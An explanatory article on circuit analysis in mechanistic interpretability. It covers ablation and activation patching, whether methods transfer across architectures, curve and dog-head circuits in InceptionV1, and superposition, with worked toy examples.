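# Circuit analysis of neural networks and whether its methods transfer across architectures

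## What circuit analysis is and what it needs from a network

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining a trained neural network. The analyst works out what the network's units respond to, reads the strengths of the connections between them, and tries to state the algorithm those connections carry out. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks' internal computations rather than only their inputs and outputs. The method in its present form dates from 2020, when a group at OpenAI applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier. The online journal Distill published the work and described the articles as early-stage exploratory research. It reported that InceptionV1 had around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one.

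Researchers have since applied circuit analysis to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and to a few other architectures. Whether it works on a new architecture depends on what it requires of a network, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

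Suppose that one layer has three neurons, which respond to wheels, to windows and to fur, each with an activation of 0 or 1. A neuron in the next layer computes

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(1 \cdot \text{wheel} + 1 \cdot \text{window} - 2 \cdot \text{fur} - 1)$$

A photograph of a car gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 1. A house has windows but no wheels, and a bicycle has wheels but no windows, so both give 0. A car with a large dog in front of it gives ReLU(−1), which is also 0. The four neurons and the weights joining them are a circuit, and its behaviour can be read from the weights alone. The two positive weights and the constant of −1 make an AND, and the −2 is a veto. If this reading is correct, changing the constant from −1 to 0 should turn the AND into an OR, and the neuron should then fire for the house. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues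 (2020) proposed this as the test of whether someone understands a circuit: they should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

A real counterpart to the toy example is a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. It can distinguish top from bottom because its layer is a convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The link between two neurons is therefore a grid, such as 5×5, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier neuron fires at one of these positions, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

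A feature can be spread across several neurons. The wheel feature, for example, might be a mixture of two neurons in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8. Such a mixture is a direction in the layer's activation space, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) defines as the space of all possible combinations of neuron activations, with the single neurons as its axes. If the two neurons connect to the car neuron with weights 2 and 1, the weight from the wheel feature to the car neuron is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Activations of (3, 4) are 5 times the wheel direction, so they add 5 × 2 = 10 to the car neuron's sum. Adding the two neurons' contributions separately gives the same result (3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10). For a direction $n_1$ in one layer and $n_2$ in the next, with $W$ the matrix of weights between the layers, Olah and colleagues give the weight between the two features as $n_1 W n_2^T$.

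The word "feature" has no settled definition. The glossary of *Zoom In* allows any function that assigns a number to the input. In an informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah found that unsatisfying because a "car and cat detector" would count as a feature just as much as a car detector. He leaned towards defining features as whatever independent units a layer's activations break down into, but admitted that this was fuzzier. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction.

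The 2022 note also explains why researchers need to find features first. Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, its activations to memory and its features to variables. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight without understanding the activations it connects. By this analogy, a new architecture is a new machine, and a tool for reverse engineering programs written for one processor usually won't work unchanged on another.

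### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* bases circuit analysis on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative". They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim turned out to be badly wrong, but they thought a strong statement was worth that risk. To support their claims about features and circuits, they could point to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, though they conceded that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For universality, they had only what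 they called anecdotal evidence that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recurred in several vision networks.

*Zoom In* also describes what would be better evidence that different networks form the same features and circuits. Correlation between neurons in two networks is not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies are different features but fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, find them over several layers of many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

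### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers form hypotheses about what a circuit does from its weights, then test them by changing activations in the running network and observing the output. The simplest such change is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. For example, if the toy network's wheel neuron is set to zero while the network processes the car photograph, the car neuron computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

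Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the component that produced the activation handles information about the landmark. Ablation would disrupt everything the component carries, including the information that the sentence is in English, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. The experimenter can therefore study a different feature by changing the second prompt. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, for example, would locate the components that handle language.

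The direction of copying affects what an experiment shows. In the toy network, a blank picture makes every activation zero. Copying only the wheel activation from the run on the car photograph into the run on the blank picture leaves the car neuron at 0, because the windows are missing. Copying only the window activation also leaves it at 0. An experimenter who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither activation matters. Copying the blank picture's wheel activation into the run on the car photograph, however, drops the car neuron to 0. In the OR version of the network, copying either activation from the car photograph is enough to activate the car neuron, and replacing only one with its blank-picture value leaves the neuron active. Heimersheim and Nanda also use AND and OR gates to show that copying from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether a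 component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

A patch can also target a single connection. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines such a patch as one that sends the new value to only one later component, while every other component still receives the original. Experimenters can therefore test a circuit's edges as well as its nodes.

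### Two kinds of transfer

Olah and colleagues wrote that the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to circuits research, though it would change what is worth doing. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society, study those, and hope that the models stop changing every year. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, go further, arguing that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. That seems too strong, because a circuit found in one model is still a fact about that model even if it appears nowhere else. But researchers would have to start over with each new model, and their results would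 soon go out of date.

The effort needed to analyze a new architecture depends on whether methods or findings transfer to it. Method transfer means that the same analysis procedure works on a different architecture, while finding transfer means that the same feature, circuit or algorithm appears there. Either can happen without the other. For example, Olah and colleagues mention that neuroscientists believe biological brains also contain curve detectors, so this finding would transfer to a system for which no one has a full set of weights.

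*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) applied the same causal test to language models with two variants of attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words. The most influential single attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) had a flip rate of 43 to 63 percent in models with the older variant and 20 percent in models with the newer, grouped variant. The test ran on both and found that their computation was organised differently. The models also differ in other ways, so the attention variant may not be the only cause.

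To say that two networks contain the same circuit, researchers must decide which properties have to match. They often report a circuit as a list of addresses, such as the first head in layer 3, but Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two circuits might instead correspond in their function, their rough position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, or their geometry, and a match in function is the minimum. Trott compared heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word) across four sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs from different random starting points for each size. In all four sizes, such heads tended to appear after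 about 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied considerably more than their timing. The models came from one family and had the same training data, which made this an easy test, and Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do.

Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak and strong universality. In the weak version, models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently. In the strong version, their internal representations also converge, so detailed insights and the methods built on them should transfer more readily. They find the weak version better supported.

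Their survey also states the transfer question in its current form, which is whether the concepts, tools and findings of mechanistic interpretability are specific to transformers or reflect general properties of neural computation. The question has reversed direction since 2020. Circuit analysis began in a convolutional network, but researchers built most of today's techniques for transformers, and the survey now lists convolutional networks among the places where large-scale work is lacking. It also lists diffusion models and recurrent and state-space language models, and reports that researchers have adapted some tools to the recurrent and state-space models "with varying success". That discussion does not cover spiking, energy-based or Hebbian networks.

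### Six conditions

*Zoom In* does not list what its method requires, so the six conditions below are reconstructed from the method's steps and are not an established standard. InceptionV1 meets all six at least roughly.

1. Activations are real numbers that one can read at a definite place in the network.
2. Features are directions in the space of those activations.
3. A fixed weight links two features.
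4. Computation runs once from input to output, without loops.
5. Gradients exist, so that one can calculate how a small change in the input would change an activation.
6. An intervention on one part leaves the rest of the network in a meaningful state.

Activations are easy to read in a network like InceptionV1, where every neuron has one value for each input and image position. Ablation and patching both depend on this, since an experimenter needs to locate a specific value to overwrite it.

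The idea that features are directions is an empirical hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a layer's activations are approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues cite successes, such as steering a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations, but also several counterexamples in which the representation is nonlinear. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

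Treating the connection between two neurons as a fixed weight is a slight idealisation even in InceptionV1. Many of the neurons in *Zoom In* are connected through two consecutive convolutions, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights into one, which, as they note, ignores a ReLU in between. A fixed weight fits a transformer less well, because attention recomputes the strength of the link between two words for every input.

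Circuits are usually defined as directed acyclic graphs, which contain no loops. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses this definition, as do Barez and colleagues. In such a graph, any two components are either unconnected or one is upstream of the other, so patching a component affects only what is downstream of it. If the graph had a loop, two components could each be a cause of the other.

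Circuit analysis uses gradients mainly to find out what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* starts from an image of random noise and uses derivatives to adjust it, step by step, until a chosen neuron fires strongly. Everything in the final image is there because it drives the neuron, whereas a photograph found by searching a dataset also contains things that merely accompany the cause. The procedure needs extra constraints, without which it produces high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron but resemble nothing in real images. Gradients are probably the least important of the six requirements, since searching a dataset, reading weights and ablating neurons all work without them.

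The most contested requirement, even in ordinary transformers, is that an intervention leave the rest of the network meaningful. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric example to show how patching can violate it. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them lie on the rim at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ relative to the centre. Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41 percent further out than any natural activation. The same problem arises for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. When they measured three common intervention methods on real models, all three pushed activations off their natural distribution.

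Such a shift can be harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the displacement $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ for any activation $h$, and the next layer's input is unchanged. The shift can also be what Grant and colleagues call pernicious, meaning that the unnatural state activates a pathway that is silent in normal use, and that pathway may happen to give the output the experimenter hoped for. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts an exchange in which one group showed that patching can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway and another questioned how common that is in practice. The paper contributes a benchmark that adds pathways to a real model that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts. Because the correct answers are known, one can score a detector of pernicious interventions against them.

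Ablation can also give misleading results. Setting a component's output to zero typically puts a network in a state outside the range it meets in normal use, according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), unless its training included randomly dropping layers. When an experimenter removes one component of a language model, others that were doing little can also partly take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked far less important than it was.

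A change of architecture can make the effects of a patch harder to interpret, even if it leaves the other requirements of circuit analysis unaffected. Many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router picks a few small subnetworks to process each activation. Barez and colleagues note that a patch in one such layer may change which subnetworks the later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the rerouting.

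## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most complete example of reading an algorithm from a network's weights involves ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover the range of orientations, with some gaps. The network was trained only to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and it developed the curve detectors in the process.

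The OpenAI group chose curve detectors because they fall between features that almost every researcher accepts, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubt, such as ear or face detectors. Some researchers believed that vision networks respond to little besides texture. Curves are also convenient to study because experimenters can draw any number of them, and the detectors are close enough to the input that researchers can trace their connections back to the pixels. The group expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

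Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are based on how the neurons respond to images: feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning. The other three are based on weights. They examine how the network builds the detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can write working replacements by hand. None of the seven is specific to curves, so they can be used to test any proposed feature.

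### How the neurons respond to images

Feature visualization, the gradual adjustment of a noise image until a neuron fires strongly, moves the image $x$ at each step along the gradient of the neuron's activation $a$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. *Feature Visualization* describes three constraints that keep high-frequency noise out of the result. Experimenters can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also add a learned model of natural images, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study.

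A single optimized image can still mislead. For one neuron in the layer after mixed3b, the image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimized several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and fur texture proved a better description of what the neuron detected. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the curve detectors, every image still showed curves.

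Optimization shows what drives a neuron to its maximum, but most activations fall far below that. The group therefore examined how one curve detector, 3b:379 (neuron 379 in layer mixed3b), responds to ordinary photographs. Before the ReLU, its value averages about −200, and it is positive in only 11 percent of cases. The photographs with the highest values contain curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weakly positive values come from curves that are too flat or slightly misaligned. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

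Many of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this, the researchers split the neuron's value before the ReLU into contributions from the neurons in the previous layer. This split is only approximate for curve detectors because it ignores the ReLU between their two convolutions. The researchers then used feature visualization to turn these contributions into an image, which showed that the curves in the photographs had made the neuron fire.

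Without seeing the activations, one member of the group also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels matched the activations well. When the group visualized the contributions, they found faint curves in many of the images that had activated the neuron but had no curve label. This second look is weaker evidence than the blind labelling, because anyone trying to find out why a curve detector fired is primed to see a curve.

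The labelled sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, which hides how rare strong activations are. In the full distribution, most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all, partly because of labelling errors. The group therefore also weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. For example, if a neuron outputs 50 for ten images, 500 for one and 0 for the rest, the one strong response contributes half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the output of 3b:379. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The measure cannot rule out a minor second function, and Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might occasionally fire for something else.

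Drawn curves allow more control because the experimenter sets the orientation, radius and colour. The best of them raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and whether the shape was filled in had little effect. It also responded somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, perhaps because an edge can be thought of as a curve of infinite radius. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the neuron, the group drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The neuron fired more strongly as the shapes became rounder.

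In the same experiment, barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group had varied only two properties of the drawing and suspected that the full space of pixels contains worse cases. "Curve detector" therefore describes the neuron well on ordinary images, but may not on images designed to fool it.

To test joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one curve detector. As the curve turned away from that detector's preferred orientation in either direction, its activation fell smoothly and the neighbouring detector became active instead. The ten neurons leave two large gaps near the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones near the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that features from sparse autoencoders, a later method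 for finding features spread over several neurons, fill most of them.

### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages, starting with Gabor filters, first-layer neurons that respond to an edge or stripe at one angle. The network combines these into rough line detectors called proto-lines, then combines those into detectors for lines and small early curves. In mixed3b, the fifth layer, it combines the line and early curve detectors into full curve detectors.

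Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights. For example, one filter fires when the left side of an edge is lighter, and the other fires when the right side is. If $g$ is the first filter's value before the ReLU, the two outputs are ReLU($g$) and ReLU($-g$). A neuron that adds them computes $|g|$, so it responds to the edge whichever side is lighter. Neurons in the second layer combine filters in this way. They also draw on several similar filters, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

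The third layer is a convolution with a 3×3 grid of weights, so its neurons can combine edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of them respond best to a single long line, and others to tiny curves. The curve detectors in this layer and the next also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the group calls an echo, but the detectors in mixed3b do not.

From the line detectors onwards, the network can detect a long curve by checking for a suitable line or smaller curve at each point along it, because a short piece of a curve looks much like its tangent. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how to display the weights between an earlier and a later neuron as a small picture, which makes this pattern visible. For an early and a full curve detector with the same orientation, the picture is a 5×5 grid in which the strong positive weights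 form the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. If the early detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative.

A toy version shows why both grids are useful. Suppose that a neuron detects arches (∩) and takes its input from an early arch detector, through grid $A$, and an early cup detector (∪), through grid $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0&0\\0&2&-1&2&0\\2&-1&0&-1&2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-2&0&0\\0&-2&0&-2&0\\-2&0&0&0&-2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

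An arch in the right place makes the early arch detector output 1 at the five positions along the curve. The early cup detector also outputs 0.25 at each position, which is its echo. Each position then adds 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the neuron outputs 7.5.

For a cup, the two early outputs swap. Wherever the cup crosses the arch-shaped path of weights, it adds 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 1 = −1.5, so the neuron stays at 0 no matter where the cup lies. A straight line might activate both early detectors at 0.5. It would then add 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 at each position on the path and −0.5 at each position where $A$ has a −1, so the output is again 0. Without grid $C$, a cup that crossed the path at two points would give an output of 1. Inhibition from opposing curves would therefore explain why the echoes vanish in mixed3b.

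The real weights also have finer structure. When an early detector is slightly tilted relative to the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better.

Analysts often multiply the weights of several layers together to see how neurons in non-adjacent layers are connected, but this can hide connections. With the pair of Gabor filters, for example, ignoring the two ReLUs gives a sum of $g - g = 0$, so the second-layer neuron seems to have no connection to the edge it detects. Voss and colleagues describe a real case in mixed3b, where neurons that detect object boundaries respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites such a neuron in some contexts and inhibits it in others, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

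The sixth argument concerns the connections from the curve detectors to neurons that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The weights place each curve where it belongs in the larger shape. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested this kind of composition with an automated method that removes the weights a feature does not need for a chosen set of images. For a circle detector, the method found separate subcircuits for arcs at different rotations, but a shared one for arcs of the same rotation at different sizes.

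In the next layer, deciding whether a neuron is a curve detector takes judgement. One neuron seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Rotated copies

If the weights of each curve detector followed a different plan, ten neurons would need ten explanations. They do not, because the network exhibits rotational equivariance: turning the image has the same effect as exchanging the neurons' activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the general condition as

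$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $f$ gives the activations and $g$ is the transformation. With ten evenly spaced detectors, $g$ could be a turn of 36 degrees. If the activations for some curve are (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), then after the turn they are (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The real neurons satisfy this only approximately, since their spacing is uneven.

The symmetry also appears in the weights. Rotating grids $A$ and $C$ by 90 degrees, and replacing the early arch and cup detectors with their rotated counterparts, gives a detector for a curve that bulges to the right. In general, the weights between two curve detectors depend only on the angle between their preferred orientations. Ten early detectors and ten later ones, joined by 5×5 grids, have 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights between them. If only the relative angle matters, ten different grids, with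 250 numbers in total, describe them all.

Using symmetry would reduce the whole curve circuit from about 50,000 weights to an estimated 1,000. Rotation alone reduces the count by a factor equal to the number of rotated copies, so a fiftyfold reduction presumably also depends on larger families in the earlier layers or on other symmetries, such as reflection.

Olah and colleagues tested whether the symmetry is more than a convenient description of hand-picked neurons. They trained a network roughly like InceptionV1, constraining half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. By their own account, its accuracy was abysmal because they made no effort to tune it. It still learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur that resembled those learned without these constraints. They had predicted this result, which makes it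 better evidence than a pattern found after the fact, but they judged the resemblance by eye.

Natural equivariance saves less work than the arithmetic implies, because an analyst first has to go through the neurons to find the families. One member may also have slightly different connections from the rest of its family, and an explanation of the template would not include this difference.

*Structuring Sparsity* offers a newer interpretation of the ten neurons, treating them as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation, which the paper recovers as a single block of several directions. In this view, the neurons sample the circle of orientations coarsely and sparse autoencoders divide it more finely, but neither the neurons nor the autoencoder features are the natural unit. The weights between the neurons stay the same under this interpretation, but assuming that one feature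 corresponds to one direction would be a simplification for curves.

### Writing the weights by hand

The seventh and most demanding argument is that if the group had understood the algorithm, its members should have been able to write it without copying the learned weights. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network. The result has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the handwritten curve detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations.

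The handwritten version handles colour and texture less well than the trained network. There, shape-detecting neurons gradually incorporate information about texture and other cosmetic properties from layer to layer, and the handwritten version probably lacks much of this. Tests using drawn curves on plain backgrounds would not show this difference.

The experiment shows that the algorithm the group described is sufficient to detect curves. It provides weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else, because two networks can agree on drawn curves and differ on photographs. Still, few claims about the inside of a neural network have been tested in a way that could so clearly show them to be wrong. The handwritten detectors would probably not have worked if the group had misunderstood an important step.

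### Dogs facing left and right

Curve detectors are close to the input, and the shapes they detect are simple enough to draw. A circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers, shows that the approach can also work deeper in the network. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dogs. Over three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each layer, and then both excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

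Suppose $l$ and $r$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. With mutual inhibition, the pathways output ReLU($l - r$) and ReLU($r - l$). If $l = 1$ and $r = 0$, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the final neuron gets 1. If $l$ and $r$ are both 1, the pathways cancel and the final neuron gets 0. Olah and colleagues therefore say the circuit has some of the properties of an XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The real circuit is less strict because parts of heads also influence the later neurons through more direct routes.

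The spatial weights suggest that the network responds to how an animal's parts are arranged, rather than to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, head detectors excite a neuron for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. Olah also reports that when the group removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck from this circuit, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is the kind of prediction from weights to behaviour that *Zoom In* calls for, although the slides that report it give no error rates.

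Some of the seven arguments take more work to apply in deeper layers. Drawing a curve takes a few lines of code, but making synthetic dog heads at controlled angles requires a 3D model. Olah and colleagues found that the arguments from weights remained easy to apply, so analysis of deeper layers relies more on them.

### Small weights and manual labour

The readable grids contain the largest weights, but each neuron also has many small connections, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much these matter. They suspect the small connections could matter a good deal, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a later layer, for instance, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one participant worried that researchers might learn to tell stories about 95 percent of a network's weights while missing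 something important in the other 5 percent. Another suggested rebuilding the understood part separately and measuring how much performance the rebuilt version loses. Such a measurement would be more informative than a resemblance between tuning curves.

Feature visualizations of the ten curve detectors show unexplained short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. These lines could reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, help detect fur, increase contrast, or be a side effect of how the network builds lines. The researchers did not clearly favour any of these explanations.

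Olah estimated that by 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage of the early layers, which contain only 1,056 neurons. It was often quick to find out roughly what a neuron does, and the group says it grasped the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, but checking took months. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) concludes that larger models and harder tasks will require methods that find both the features and the relevant subgraphs automatically.

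### What depends on convolution

Most of the tests on images do not need a convolutional network. Tests with rotated photographs or drawn curves require only an activation to record, and feature visualization also needs a gradient. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reuses the drawn-curve test, with hardly any change, on transformers that process images as a grid of patches. It puts a curve in every patch, takes a feature's highest activation over the patches, and plots that activation against the curve's angle.

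Reading the weights as pictures depends on convolution. The grid of weights between two neurons is a picture because its rows and columns stand for relative positions in the image, and the same grid applies everywhere. In a fully connected network, the first layer learns separate copies of the same edge detector for different positions, and a single weight links each pair of neurons. The tangent rule might still hold there, but an analyst would see it only after finding all the copies and arranging them by location. Olah and colleagues consider the reuse of weights across positions one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of translated copies of each visual feature where InceptionV1 has one neuron.

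The handwritten network benefits from the same property, since its designers had to specify each grid only once. InceptionV1 learned rotational symmetry from photographs, and its architecture does not enforce it. Analysts therefore cannot count on saving similar effort with another architecture, or with data that lacks such symmetry.

Another participant in the discussion of *Zoom In* doubted that very deep networks with residual connections would decompose in this way. Each layer in such a network adds a change to its input instead of replacing it, which this participant saw as more like continuous adjustment of the data than steps a person could follow. Curve detectors do appear in residual networks, so the objection does not hold for that feature. It is stronger for the circuit, because a neuron in a residual network receives the sum of many earlier layers' outputs, and the grid from one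 layer to the next shows only part of that input. A third participant raised the case of a recurrent network that has learned to act as a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states according to its input. The network's computation might be mostly hard to unravel and still matter a great deal to its behavior.

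## Neurons with several meanings and sparse autoencoders in InceptionV1

Curve detectors suit circuit analysis because each neuron corresponds closely to one feature. Other neurons in InceptionV1 are harder to describe. Neuron 4e:55 (neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues applied feature visualization to it, the images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron was not responding to some subtle property that they share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

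Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Suppose that 4e:55 excites a neuron in the next layer that responds to both trucks and dogs. The weight might exist because car fronts are evidence for trucks, because cat legs resemble dog legs, or for both reasons, and an analyst can't tell which from the weight alone. Between two neurons with five meanings each, a single weight covers 25 possible connections, which an analyst can't examine separately. Ablation has the same problem, since setting 4e:55 to zero removes information about both cats and cars.

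The mixed4c neuron that detects windows above wheels responds only to cars, but the next layer spreads its car feature over dog neurons. Because the network had a clean car feature before mixing it with others, Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, rather than the result of a failure to learn to separate the things they respond to. They named the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell whether a picture shows a car or a dog, as long as the two rarely appear together.

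### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller number of activations $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network assigns to one feature. In a layer with $n$ neurons, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions to store more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

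The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read out a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Doing this for every pair of directions gives the matrix $W^TW$, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix:

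$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If only feature 1 is active, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the output has the right two features active, but at half their true strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an input with no active features.

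Neither neuron has a single meaning in this arrangement. The first outputs 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for feature 2 or feature 3, while the second outputs 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3.

Superposition is more worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in 100 of the inputs with any feature has more than one, so the network almost always recovers its input. If each feature is present half the time, more than half of the inputs with any feature have several, and errors are frequent.

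Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks respond to this trade-off. They trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls an arrangement partial when it stores more features than there are dimensions but drops some, and full when it stores them all.

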